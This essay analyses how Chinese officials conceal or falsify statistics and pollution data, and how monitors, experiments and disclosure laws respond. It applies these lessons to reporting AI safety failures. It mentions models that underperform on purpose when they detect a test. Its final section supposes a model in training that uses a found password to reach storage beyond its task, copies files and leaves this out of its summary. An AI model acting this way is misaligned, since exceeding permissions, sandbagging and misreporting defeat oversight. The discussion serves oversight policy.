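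If the researcher instead finds 36 reports in the lower range and 4 in the upper one, about 16 seem to have moved down. Economists call such a pile-up next to a limit "bunching". It also gives a rough idea of how many deaths were left out. A province with 103 deaths has to omit at least three to stay within the limit. If the 16 provinces had to omit an average of at least three each, their reports would leave out at least 48 deaths in total.

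In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a programme that from 2004 gave each Chinese province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident. Officials could be denied promotion if deaths exceeded a ceiling. In every category, many reported totals fell just under the ceiling and few just over it, which Fisman and Wang took as a sign of manipulation.

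Officials might also have stayed within their ceilings honestly. A province close to its ceiling in November could shut dangerous mines until the new year, which would save lives and still produce bunching. Recording a late December death in January would have the same effect on the figures without preventing any deaths. The programme may well have done some good, since deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. But those incentives also gave city officials more reason to hide deaths, and the same problem makes it hard to interpret the fall in major accidents after the 2018 veto reform. A bunching test could help in the case of the 2018 reform, because an unusually large number of accidents with exactly two recorded deaths would suggest that officials were leaving out the third.

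Growth figures also bunch, with very few provinces reporting growth below their own target and many reporting growth just above it, according to a working paper described by the political science site Good Authority. The innocent explanation is more plausible here than for deaths, because officials can speed up a construction project to reach a growth target or set a target they know they can meet.

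Bunching reveals only distortion that depends on the limit. If every province left out a tenth of its deaths, whatever the total, all the reported figures would be too low, but they would not bunch near the limit.

Fisman and Wang also compared listed industrial firms from 2008 to 2013, as summarised in NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. In firms with a senior executive who had once held a high government post, 0.084 workers per 1,000 died each year, compared with 0.024 in other firms. Their preferred estimate is that the death rate in these connected firms was two to three times as high. The difference also appeared when they compared the same firm at different times, which makes it less likely that connected firms were simply in more dangerous industries.

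*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, by Fisman and Wang, reports that inspectors recorded fewer major safety violations at politically connected firms than at other firms in years without a fatal accident. In years with a fatal accident, the difference disappeared. Most likely, inspectors overlooked violations at well-connected firms until a death made that impossible, though they may also have looked harder at every firm where someone had died.

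The connection between political ties and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to be promoted. Those regulators may have enforced the rules better or recorded fewer of the deaths.

### What predicts distortion

These studies do not directly measure ambition, the usual explanation. Wallace uses the timing of leadership changes as a stand-in for it, and the Liaoning governor was describing other people's motives. Ambition also doesn't explain the geography especially well, since the leaders of the rich coastal provinces are among the most powerful politicians in China and presumably among the most ambitious, yet their figures look sound.

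One possible reason, which Xiong mentions, is that fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong meet their targets easily. Some commentators think these provinces even underreport growth, to send less tax to Beijing and save some growth to report in a bad year. If this explanation is right, an official's distance from the target matters at least as much as how badly the official wants promotion, which would also explain why the worst figures came from the struggling north-east.

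The evidence that numerical targets contribute to concealment is stronger. Provinces inflated investment and industrial output, which counted towards promotion, but not consumption. Reported deaths bunched at ceilings the state had set. But concealment also happens without targets, since the propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study withheld complaints even though it had no quota to stay under. Targets may determine how officials hide bad news more than whether they do. An official who misses a target has to falsify the figure to hide it, while one who writes summaries can leave the bad news out.

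Patronage can encourage or discourage concealment. In the city Pan and Chen studied, ties between city leaders and a county protected the county from bad news about it. By contrast, Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, found that local officials with informal ties to leaders above them were less likely to falsify growth. They used a machine-learning model to estimate a plausible growth rate and treated any excess in the reported rate as falsification. They argue that informal channels can substitute for formal reports.

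These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of ties. An official with access to a patron doesn't need impressive statistics to get noticed, but an official with a friend in the county has someone to protect. Similarly, the head of a leading AI company who can speak to the premier might depend less on flattering reports, while a city regulator with friends at that company might have more reason to produce them.

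Officials can hide bad news more easily when their superiors cannot check. Nian (2023) argues in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* that the problem is particularly severe in China because Beijing relies heavily on GDP to judge local leaders and has few alternative sources of information, such as a free press or protests. The worst case on record is the famine of 1959–61. Local leaders exaggerated harvests to support Mao Zedong's plans, and the state took grain from the countryside based on those figures. China exported large amounts of grain during the famine, in which about 30 million people died.

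Xiong doesn't expect such a fatal breakdown to happen again, because the leadership now has many other ways to learn about the economy. But these help only if superiors use them to check what they are told. Provincial officials could have read online the complaints that the department Pan and Chen studied left out of its reports.

It is hard to say which of these causes matters most. A struggling province with a demanding target may also have an ambitious leader who controls its statistical office, and none of the studies isolates one of these causes from the others. The comparison of investment with consumption comes closest, because the same officials reported both figures to the same superiors.

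### The revised Statistics Law

Falsifying statistics was already illegal when Liaoning did it. The finance ministry called the province's conduct a "severe breach of national law" and in the same statement praised local officials for their integrity in admitting it. Those officials were confessing to what their predecessors had done, so the praise only partly resembles the lenience that economists recommend for people who report themselves.

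In September 2024, China's legislature revised the Statistics Law. The revision increases fines for companies that supply false data and makes local governments responsible for preventing and punishing falsified statistics. But the leaders of those governments often have a reason to falsify statistics themselves.

Reducing local governments' control over the figures may therefore achieve more than the new penalties. Large companies have entered their data directly into a national database since 2012, although Chen and colleagues note that local governments still find ways to skew the companies' entries. Since 2019, the national bureau has also calculated each province's GDP itself. That should have stopped the provincial figures from adding up to more than national GDP, but matching totals don't prove that the underlying company data weren't falsified.

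### How much the official figures still reveal

After the Liaoning admission, the head of the statistics bureau, Ning Jizhe, said the false data were mostly fiscal revenue and national statistics were reliable, according to a news item on the bank ICBC's website. Ning was defending the bureau, but the research supports a weaker version of his claim. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the economists who put the overstatement at 1.8 points, does not believe Chinese statistics are very far from the truth, and he found inconsistencies in Singapore's national accounts too. An error of one or two points a year would add up over a decade but would not hide a collapse.

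Economists disagree about whether China's national figures overstate or understate growth. Prasad thinks that official figures may miss some of the growth in services, much of it in businesses that are hard to tax. A 2017 working paper by Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin is titled *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. China's full economic census in 2004 showed that the provinces' growth rates had been about right on average. Wallace notes that this may have been luck, because the output the provinces invented happened to be about as large as the services they had failed to count.

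The studies of falsification also depend on accurate official data. Wallace uses the state's electricity figures, and Chen and colleagues use its tax receipts. If officials falsified every series equally well, these methods would find nothing. The discrepancies they find suggest that officials mostly distort the figures that affect their careers and leave many others alone. Electricity figures are not always reliable, though. Around 2000, local authorities underreported coal use because Beijing had ordered small, dangerous mines to close.

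### Concealment without a statistical trace

Each of these methods needs something to compare a report with. Pan and Chen needed a leak, the growth studies needed a second measure of the economy, and a bunching test needs a known limit with many reports on either side of it. None of them will detect a county that hides a problem if nobody else has recorded the problem and the county has no target for it.

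Alarming model behaviour is much closer to that case than to GDP. There is no official count of such incidents for each company, so researchers cannot check whether totals bunch just below a limit. There is also no independent measurement, like an electricity meter reading, that would show when a model deceives its testers. Even if every leading developer published a yearly total, there are so few of them that a researcher would struggle to tell a suspicious pattern from chance.

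## Reforms and experiments that send information past local officials

A government can create an independent measure of a problem where none exists, as China did for air pollution. Cities used to measure their own air, and the central government judged city leaders partly by those figures. In the 2010s, the central government installed monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing, and economists could compare the figures from before and after the change. Other researchers have run experiments to see how local governments react when citizens or outside groups threaten to expose them.

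### Blue-sky days

From 2006 to 2010, air quality made up a fifth of the annual environmental grade that the state gave 113 large cities. The air quality score depended on the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. A city earned nothing if fewer than 30 percent of its days qualified and all 20 points if more than 85 percent did. In between, each extra blue-sky day in a year was worth about a tenth of a point. How far a day's index was above or below the limit made no difference to the score, so officials had most to gain from slightly lowering readings just above it.

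Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of manipulation in confidential daily air pollution readings for all 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They checked whether the number of days dropped suddenly just above the limit. This test is similar to the bunching test for accident deaths but stricter, because officials who close factories or ban cars on a smoggy day can honestly bring more days under the limit, but they cannot control the air precisely enough to cause a sudden drop there.

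About half the cities had such a break in their readings of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Readings of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, had no break. Like the provinces that inflated investment but not consumption, the cities seem to have altered only the figure that mattered. Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility. Pollution tends to build up without wind, but residents had little reason to doubt a good figure on a clear day.

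*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials in Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days reported each year. But like the bunching test, these methods miss any city that lowers all its readings.

### What the automatic monitors found

The automatic monitors were part of the "war on pollution" that the central government launched in 2013. The national network grew to about 1,500 stations in 367 cities. A station in Xi'an, for example, sent its data every hour to the national monitoring centre for publication online, according to a court case summarised by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

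Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used this in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* to measure how inaccurate the earlier figures were, making 654 comparisons of reported PM10 just before and just after a switch. A cold week or a new national policy could explain a jump in one city, but not a series of jumps that each coincided with a different city's switch.

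Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35/135). Some of the difference may come from the change of instruments, but a gap this large is hard to explain by equipment alone in a country where half the big cities already had suspicious breaks in their data. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, so many residents had apparently believed the old figures and protected themselves too little.

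### Cotton, mist cannons and contracts

With the monitors in place, city officials no longer reported air quality themselves, but city environmental bureaus still maintained the equipment. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors and sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low. Police arrested five of them in October 2016, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

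Officials could also improve the readings without touching the monitor, by cleaning the air around it. In November 2017, the city of Shaoyang in Hunan sent two trucks with mist cannons, bought to fight dust at construction sites, to spray water near two monitoring stations during a bout of smog. Caixin Global's *What Bad Air* (2018) reports that the provincial environmental department exposed the case. The readings in Shaoyang were accurate for the air at the monitors but did not reflect the air that residents breathed.

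The city of Linfen in Shanxi went further after the environment ministry summoned its government over air pollution in January 2017. Two months later, the head of the city's environmental bureau, Zhang Wenqing, asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*. The people who tampered with the stations were to be paid 3,000 yuan a month and wore masks, hats and helmets to avoid being recognised. The national monitoring centre noticed abnormal readings only about a year later, and inspectors found tampering at six stations. A court sent Zhang and four others to prison for six months to two years, and another 11 people received shorter terms in detention, China Daily reported.

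The monitors made falsification harder and riskier but did not end it. Zhang needed at least 15 accomplices, any of whom could have talked, whereas a bureau chief under the old system needed only a cooperative clerk to lower a figure. The tampering also left traces in the data that analysts in Beijing could spot.

The ministry had already tried to close the gap in 2016 by taking maintenance of the stations away from the cities and giving it to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Each firm looked after cities scattered over several provinces so that it would not develop close ties with any one local government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities built ties with the firms anyway by giving them other work. Among cities and firms that did business with each other at some point, the chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring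 firm in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points compared with the other five firms, from a base of 12.5 percent. The contracts were mostly for additional monitoring stations in industrial zones and outlying areas.

After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, but satellite estimates of fine particles over the same stations did not change. A real improvement should have appeared in both. Satellites measure ground-level pollution much less precisely than monitors do, but no city or contractor can interfere with them. Cities also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. A career motive seems likely, because the contracts became more common mainly in cities whose Party secretary was 57 or younger and could still hope for promotion.

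The cities chose when to sign these contracts, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. The distortion was also much smaller than the 35 percent jump when monitoring was automated, which suggests that the reforms kept most of their value. Even so, Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that heavily polluted cities with such contracts lost real improvement equal to 65 to 130 percent of the average gain from real-time monitoring.

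The centre has since tightened the rules again with a regulation on environmental monitoring, which the premier signed in 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and aims to make monitoring more automated, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025). It allows fines and industry bans for the individuals responsible as well as their organisations. CGTN reports that it also encourages remote sensing, which doesn't require access to the site.

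### Central inspection teams

Beijing also sends out environmental inspection teams that report directly to the central government. Recently retired ministers or provincial leaders head the teams. Their rank matters because the head of a national bureau may hesitate to contradict a provincial Party secretary.

Sulphur dioxide concentrations at coal power plants fell by about a quarter during the teams' inspections and returned to their earlier levels after the teams left. Plants had switched on their scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, or temporarily cut their output. Plants that answered to the central government resumed their earlier practices fastest, so answering directly to Beijing did not make plants more compliant.

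Residents could file complaints during the inspections, but these did not make the improvement last, and the dirtiest plants did not attract more complaints. Sulphur dioxide is invisible, and residents may not have known which chimney it came from. The centre can learn from an inspection what a plant can do under pressure, but it needs measurements that continue after the inspectors leave to learn what the plant does on an ordinary day.

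### A threat to tell superiors

Experiments can isolate effects that inspections and reforms leave mixed together. The largest test of whether Chinese officials fear their superiors' attention is *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, for which Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 county governments. They wrote as a fictitious unemployed man with a sick mother and a son at school, asking how to get a basic welfare payment after his residential committee had turned him down.

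The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The first contained only the request. The second added that the man would have to report the matter to higher officials if the county could not solve it. In the third, he said that he and neighbours with the same difficulty would work out what they could do together. In the fourth, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing Party member.

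Counties answered 32 percent of the plain requests. The threat to tell superiors raised the rate by 8 percentage points and the hint of collective action raised it by 10. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Mentioning party loyalty added 4 points, which was not statistically significant. In terms of the reporting threshold, the threat to tell superiors raised the chance that they would hear of a neglected request, so some officials who would have ignored it found it safer to reply.

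An official gives up very little by replying, however. The experiment measured whether counties answered, and a polite letter that directed the man back to his committee counted as an answer. The request also accused nobody of anything serious. Officials might have reacted very differently to corruption complaints, which the propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study tended to withhold from the province.

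### Outside ratings and public complaints

*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) tested whether outside monitoring makes Chinese cities more likely to publish the pollution information that the law requires, such as which firms have broken the rules. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, an environmental group founded by the former journalist Ma Jun, rates cities' disclosure from 0 to 100. A city that meets all the legal requirements and does nothing more gets 60.

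The researchers and the institute scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They published the scores of 25, chosen at random, and kept the others secret. Both groups began at about 40. After a year, the cities with published scores had reached 48.8 and the others 41.5, so publication had added 7.3 points. After two years the gap was 6.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large 6 percent of the time. The cities with published scores were still below the legal minimum on average.

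Anderson and colleagues explain the effect with a small model in which a ministry decides whether to check a city and the city decides whether to obey. If a check costs the ministry 1 and recovers 4 when it finds a violation, checking is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of cities disobey. When fewer do, the ministry stops checking and disobedience rises again, so the disobedience rate settles at 1/4. An outside group that does half the ministry's work lowers the cost to 0.5 and the rate to 1/8. Harsher punishment does not change the rate in this model, because the ministry responds by checking less often.

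The experiment fits this account. Social media posts, petitions and news coverage showed little sign that the public had noticed the ratings, so pressure from above is the likelier reason for the improvement, though nobody observed it directly. Scoring one city took about a week, which is a lot for a ministry with hundreds of cities to watch. The researchers picked cities that seemed likely to respond, so 7 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. The score also measures only how much a city publishes, not whether all the figures are true.

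Sometimes local governments can use the information themselves. 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes an experiment in which environmental groups helped clean up badly polluted urban waterways by sharing their measurements with local officials, who had orders to fix the pollution.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in which regulators already had the information, so more of it would not have helped. China's 24,620 biggest industrial polluters have equipment that sends hourly emissions data to regulators and public websites, but a third of them broke the limits at least once in 2019. Environmental officials explained to the researchers that city leaders unofficially asked them to go easy on important employers, but that a protest about pollution could end a career.

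For eight months in 2020, volunteers complained about firms' violations soon after they occurred. The researchers randomly assigned firms to receive either private complaints, made by phone, official website or direct message, or public ones on the social media platform Weibo. They left a seventh of the firms alone. Compared with that group, private complaints reduced violations by about 24 percent and public complaints by about 62 percent. Firms that received public complaints also had a 12 percent lower concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions.

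The public and private complaints had essentially the same wording, so publicity made the difference. The researchers then paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which made an on-site investigation nearly 65 percent more likely. Even this little attention was enough to suggest to an official that others might be watching. Buntaine and colleagues found no sign that regulators neglected other firms to make time for the complaints. Cleaning up was also fairly easy, because most large plants already owned the necessary equipment and had turned it off to save energy. A company that would have to redesign its product might resist for longer.

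### Counterparts for an AI model

These efforts worked when the central government wanted to know the answer and could measure the problem with an instrument that local officials didn't control. In the two pollution experiments, outsiders were also free to publish what they found. An AI regulator would similarly need to want accurate information, have ways to measure safety failures that AI companies don't control, and have outsiders who are free to publish their findings.

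Measurement is the most developed of these approaches. An air monitor measures micrograms of particles per cubic metre, and a tester can similarly count how often a model does something its developers forbade in a thousand attempts. The common safety test that Chinese authorities began to build in July 2026 could produce such figures for the failures it covers. But the national standards committee has described models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. This resembles a power plant turning on its scrubbers for inspectors, a problem addressed with equipment that kept measuring during normal operation. For an AI model, the equivalent would be automatic records of what it does in everyday use, sent to someone other than its developer.

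Control of the instrument is a much bigger obstacle, because an AI company owns the model, the computers it runs on and usually the records of its behaviour. It could give a state laboratory a different version from the one its own engineers use. A private testing firm that hoped to sell other services to AI developers would have the same conflict of interest as the six monitoring firms. A published model is the closest equivalent to a satellite, because anyone with enough computing power can download and test it without the company's help. This does not help with unreleased models, and engineers may see the first signs of trouble months before a release.

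The centre did not always want accurate information about air pollution. In 2000 it dropped nitrogen oxides from its list of regulated pollutants when growing car traffic made the limit hard to meet. It did not set a standard for PM2.5, the fine particles that do the most damage to health, until 2012. Smog eventually became too visible to ignore, and people protested about it. The centre's 2026 guidelines on AI agents mention loss of control, so there is some official demand for bad news about AI. But a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory has not yet hurt anyone, and nobody protests about it.

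Outsiders had unusual freedom to speak about pollution. The law gave citizens a right to complain, the state published the data they complained about, and the environment ministry welcomed outside groups. Academics and testing institutes in China can examine AI models that are already public, but they don't get hourly data from inside the companies. Employees see what happens there, but some are bound by secrecy rules that don't apply to people living near a factory.

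### Problems nobody has defined

All of these results concern standards that officials had set in advance, such as a limit on PM10 or a rule about what a city must publish. Even so, graduate students in the 2020 experiment had to check the 12,596 apparent violations in the raw emissions data by hand, and they found that only 5,366 were real. The rest came from faulty equipment or from plants that had stopped production. Reports of strange behaviour by AI models would probably include a larger share of false alarms and take more skill to sort, because there is no agreed limit to check them against.

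A monitor also detects only what its designers chose to measure. Before 2012, honest cities with accurate PM10 monitors could have met every target without reporting PM2.5 levels to Beijing. The direct reporting system for disease did have a category for pneumonia of unknown cause, but doctors rarely used it.

None of the experiments tested whether people would report a problem that no existing reporting form covered. Researchers could test this by planting an unfamiliar fault in an AI model without warning its engineers, then recording how far reports of it went up the company and into the ministries. They would need the company's permission, and companies with the least to hide are probably the most likely to agree.

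## Legal powers to make technology companies disclose problems

Where the state has no monitor of its own, it can order the people who see a problem first to report it, and punish them if they don't. China already requires technology companies to report software flaws and network failures, in some cases within an hour. Regulators did not write these rules with alarming model behaviour in mind, so whether a rule covers it depends on how the rule defines a problem and whom it requires to report.

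### Two days to report a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. In July 2021, the industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued a rule on vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021) set out its duties in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A company that finds a vulnerability in a product it provides must check it at once, fix it promptly and report it to the industry ministry's online platform within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must tell that supplier. It must also warn customers who need to take precautions.

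Only providers have to report a flaw within two days. A company that only runs the software has to verify and repair the flaw, and the state encourages but does not require everyone else to report flaws. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is a small sum for a large technology company. The manager in charge faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

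The duty applies before anyone has exploited the flaw, so it is the closest thing China has to a model for reporting AI behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The report goes directly to a national platform, so a city government cannot hold it back. Companies must also keep logs of incoming vulnerability reports for at least six months, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, so an investigator can later check some of what a company knew.

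The rule also limits whom else researchers may tell about a flaw. They generally may not publish it before the provider has dealt with it, and during major national events they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A Chinese laboratory that found a vulnerability in a Chinese AI product therefore could not discuss it privately with Britain's AI Security Institute.

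Researchers quoted in Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* found that the rule sends vulnerabilities to the industry ministry before a fix is available, and from there to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. An unfixed flaw in widely used software is valuable to spies, which may be part of the reason Beijing demands such prompt reports. That reason would not apply to every kind of bad news about AI.

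### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The rule had been in force for less than three months when a Chinese company found one of the most serious software flaws on record in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and thousands of other programs include it. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the foundation to explain how an attacker could use Log4j to run code on other people's machines. American analysts later rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

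The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed what happened next. The volunteers began working on a fix by 29 November, in public as such projects usually do, and prepared a trial version on 6 December. Three days later, Chen warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. A Chinese security company had posted about it there, possibly after studying the trial version. The foundation released its fix on 10 December, sooner than it had planned. Within days, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

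The industry ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. A Chinese embassy official told the Board that Alibaba telephoned the ministry on 13 December. This was 19 days after Chen's email and 17 days after a two-day deadline would have expired.

On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, and would then decide whether to resume it. The ministry published no statement. *Apache Log4j bug*, an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, explains that membership was a form of official recognition, so losing it could hurt the company's business, though nobody could say by how much.

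The rule does not forbid companies from reporting a flaw to foreigners first, though the episode is often told as a company being punished for doing so. It requires providers to alert the maker of a faulty component, and its ban on sharing details abroad exempts the product's provider, here Apache. It is also uncertain whether Alibaba missed a legal deadline. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and the Board reads the two-day reporting duty as covering only Alibaba's own products that contained the program. Some of its products very probably did contain it, given how widely companies used Log4j. The criticism that reached the press was that Alibaba Cloud had failed to report to the authorities "in a timely manner".

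In July 2022, however, the embassy official read the US Board a statement on the ministry's behalf that called Alibaba's discovery, and its report to the software's provider, "worthy of recognition". The official would not answer further questions, and the Board could not verify why the ministry had suspended the partnership.

The obvious lesson for a company's lawyers is to notify the ministry on the same day they notify the software's maker. A second message takes little effort, and the ministry may punish a company for not sending one even where the legal duty is debatable. Alibaba also lost official favour, which probably worried it more than a fine of at most 500,000 yuan. Regulators can withdraw favour from an AI company too, even if no rule required it to report the problem.

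Alibaba got into trouble only because its engineer had found the flaw. A competitor that had never examined Log4j had nothing to report. The Board worried that the alleged punishment would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, but it offered no evidence that this had happened. The Log4j flaw was also hard to keep secret, since anyone could read the code and others soon noticed the problem. When an unreleased AI model misbehaves in a company's own laboratory, a third party is much less likely to tell the ministry first.

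### Hours to report a network incident

Since 1 November 2025, a CAC measure has also required anyone who owns, manages or provides services through a network in China to sort each cybersecurity incident into one of four grades of severity and report those in the top three. The measure brought together duties that several laws had already imposed. Most companies must tell the provincial office of the CAC within four hours of learning of such an incident. The limit is two hours for bodies under central government departments and one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

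DLA Piper's *China* (2025), a law firm's guide to the measure, lists examples of incidents serious enough that companies must report them. They include a leak of more than a million people's personal data, direct losses above 5 million yuan, and an attack on a company's website that leads to more than 10,000 views of illegal content. A company that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later. Within 30 days of resolving an incident, a company must submit an analysis of the causes, the damage and who was responsible.

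Unlike vulnerability reports, most incident reports pass through a province. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's translation, give the provincial office one hour to forward a report to the national CAC and hold officials who fail to comply accountable under the law. That leaves little time to bargain over what to tell Beijing. But officials can break reporting rules, as Hubei's did in January 2020, and the deadline does not help if the provincial office persuades the company to choose a lower grade for the incident. The CAC also runs a hotline, 12387, and encourages outside organisations and individuals to report serious incidents, so it can learn of them even when the company stays silent, if an outsider knows about them.

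The measure relies on the penalties in existing laws and creates no new fines. Companies and the people responsible face heavier punishment if a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm. A company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, and so may its responsible staff. This resembles the lenience that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, but DLA Piper warns that a report may prompt officials to ask about other matters, such as whether the company sent data abroad lawfully or obtained users' consent. The lenience covers the incident but not other violations that officials find, so a company with such violations to hide has more to lose by reporting. DLA Piper advises a careful internal assessment before any report, which is hard to do within four hours.

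Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the potential penalties for not reporting incidents. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is now 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual, according to Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog. If reporting an incident would delay a product launch and cost a company 30 million yuan, a fine of 10 million would not by itself make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the company were certain to be caught. The company would also need to fear for its licence or official standing. The fine for individuals may have more effect, because the manager who would pay it does not personally bear the cost of a delayed launch.

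Both the duty and the heavier penalties depend on harm. The measure defines an incident as an event that damages networks, information systems or data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Software defects can be a cause, so a misbehaving AI model could trigger the duty, but only after it had done damage.

### Rules written for AI

The same amendments add a new Article 20, the first mention of AI in the Cybersecurity Law. Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a legal news item, describes the article as affirming state support for AI development. According to AI Safety in China, the article also commits the state to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Inside Privacy notes that the article has no implementing mechanisms, though more specific rules may follow.

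Companies have more concrete duties under the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require many services offered to the public to register before launch. Teng (2023) reports that regulators narrowed the draft rules to cover only AI available to the public, leaving out research and development. Jeremy Daum, who runs the blog China Law Translate, thought the change might mean that Beijing felt it was in an AI race and had to stay competitive. As a result, the rules don't cover the period when engineers are most likely to see a new model do something unexpected.

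A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what a registered service should do. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that it closely follows the CAC's interest in content. The standard lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of these risks. The list does not include the risk that a model deceives its testers, exceeds its permissions or resists shutdown.

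Parts of the standard go further. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. They must promptly deal with safety problems they find while the service is running and give the public a way to complain. But these requirements do not include reporting what they find to the regulator. A company could discover that its chatbot misleads users, retrain it and comply with the standard without telling the CAC.

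The 2026 rules on emotional-companion AI also require companies to report danger to someone other than the state. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude tools such as educational tutors and office assistants. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that if a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. The final rules also ban virtual partners for minors. These duties may save lives, but they concern individual users, and they would reveal a fault in the model only if somebody looked for a pattern across many cases.

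A measure that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026 does cover research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution can pay an outside centre for a review, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of a project. Much depends on standards that state institutes have yet to write.

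### A model that exceeds its permissions in training

Suppose a Chinese company is training a model to fix software faults on its own. The model finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to open a storage system outside its task. It copies some files, finishes the task and does not mention the access in its summary. An engineer notices the next morning. The company has not released the model, no data left the company and nobody outside was harmed.

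Whether the vulnerability rule applies depends on how the model got in. If a flaw in software that the company sells exposed the password, the company is that software's provider and has two days to report the flaw. If the flaw was in another supplier's software, the company is a user and has to fix the problem but not report it. If an employee left the password in the wrong file, there may be no product vulnerability. Even if the company had to report a flaw, it could describe it fully to the ministry without mentioning the more alarming fact that its own model had exploited it.

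The company could argue that the model's conduct is itself a vulnerability. Even then, the duty may not apply to an unreleased model, because it concerns products that a company provides. A regulator might interpret the duty more broadly after the fact, as the ministry may have done with Alibaba, but a company that wants to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument.

The incident measure almost certainly does not require the company to report that its model hid its own unauthorised access, since the model caused no outage, large loss or leak. DLA Piper points out that other laws may still oblige companies to report minor incidents, but the company could reply that there was no incident because nothing was damaged. If the model had deleted files and caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, the company would have had four hours to report it, even though the model was still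 in training. The company would also have to report a hack that made its homepage show illegal content to 10,000 visitors.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is addressed to the state, so it imposes no duty on the company. The generative AI rules exclude research and development. If the company later offers the model to the public, GB/T 45654-2025 will require it to deal with safety problems it finds while the model is in service, but not to report this earlier episode. The companion rules do not apply to a model that repairs software.

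An ethics committee should have reviewed the project, but that review would have come before training began, when nobody knew what the model would do. Whether the committee hears about the episode depends on the company's own procedures, and even if it does, the news has only reached another part of the company. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to covering the subject, but they call for better detection and recovery.

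The remaining potential source of disclosure is an engineer at the company. Individuals can report problems through a public complaint channel that the CAC opened in June 2026 or through the 12387 hotline, but they are not required to use either. Users can complain about harmful answers they receive, but outsiders cannot report an event they never saw. An employee who did see it may be bound by the secrecy rules that reportedly cover some DeepSeek staff.

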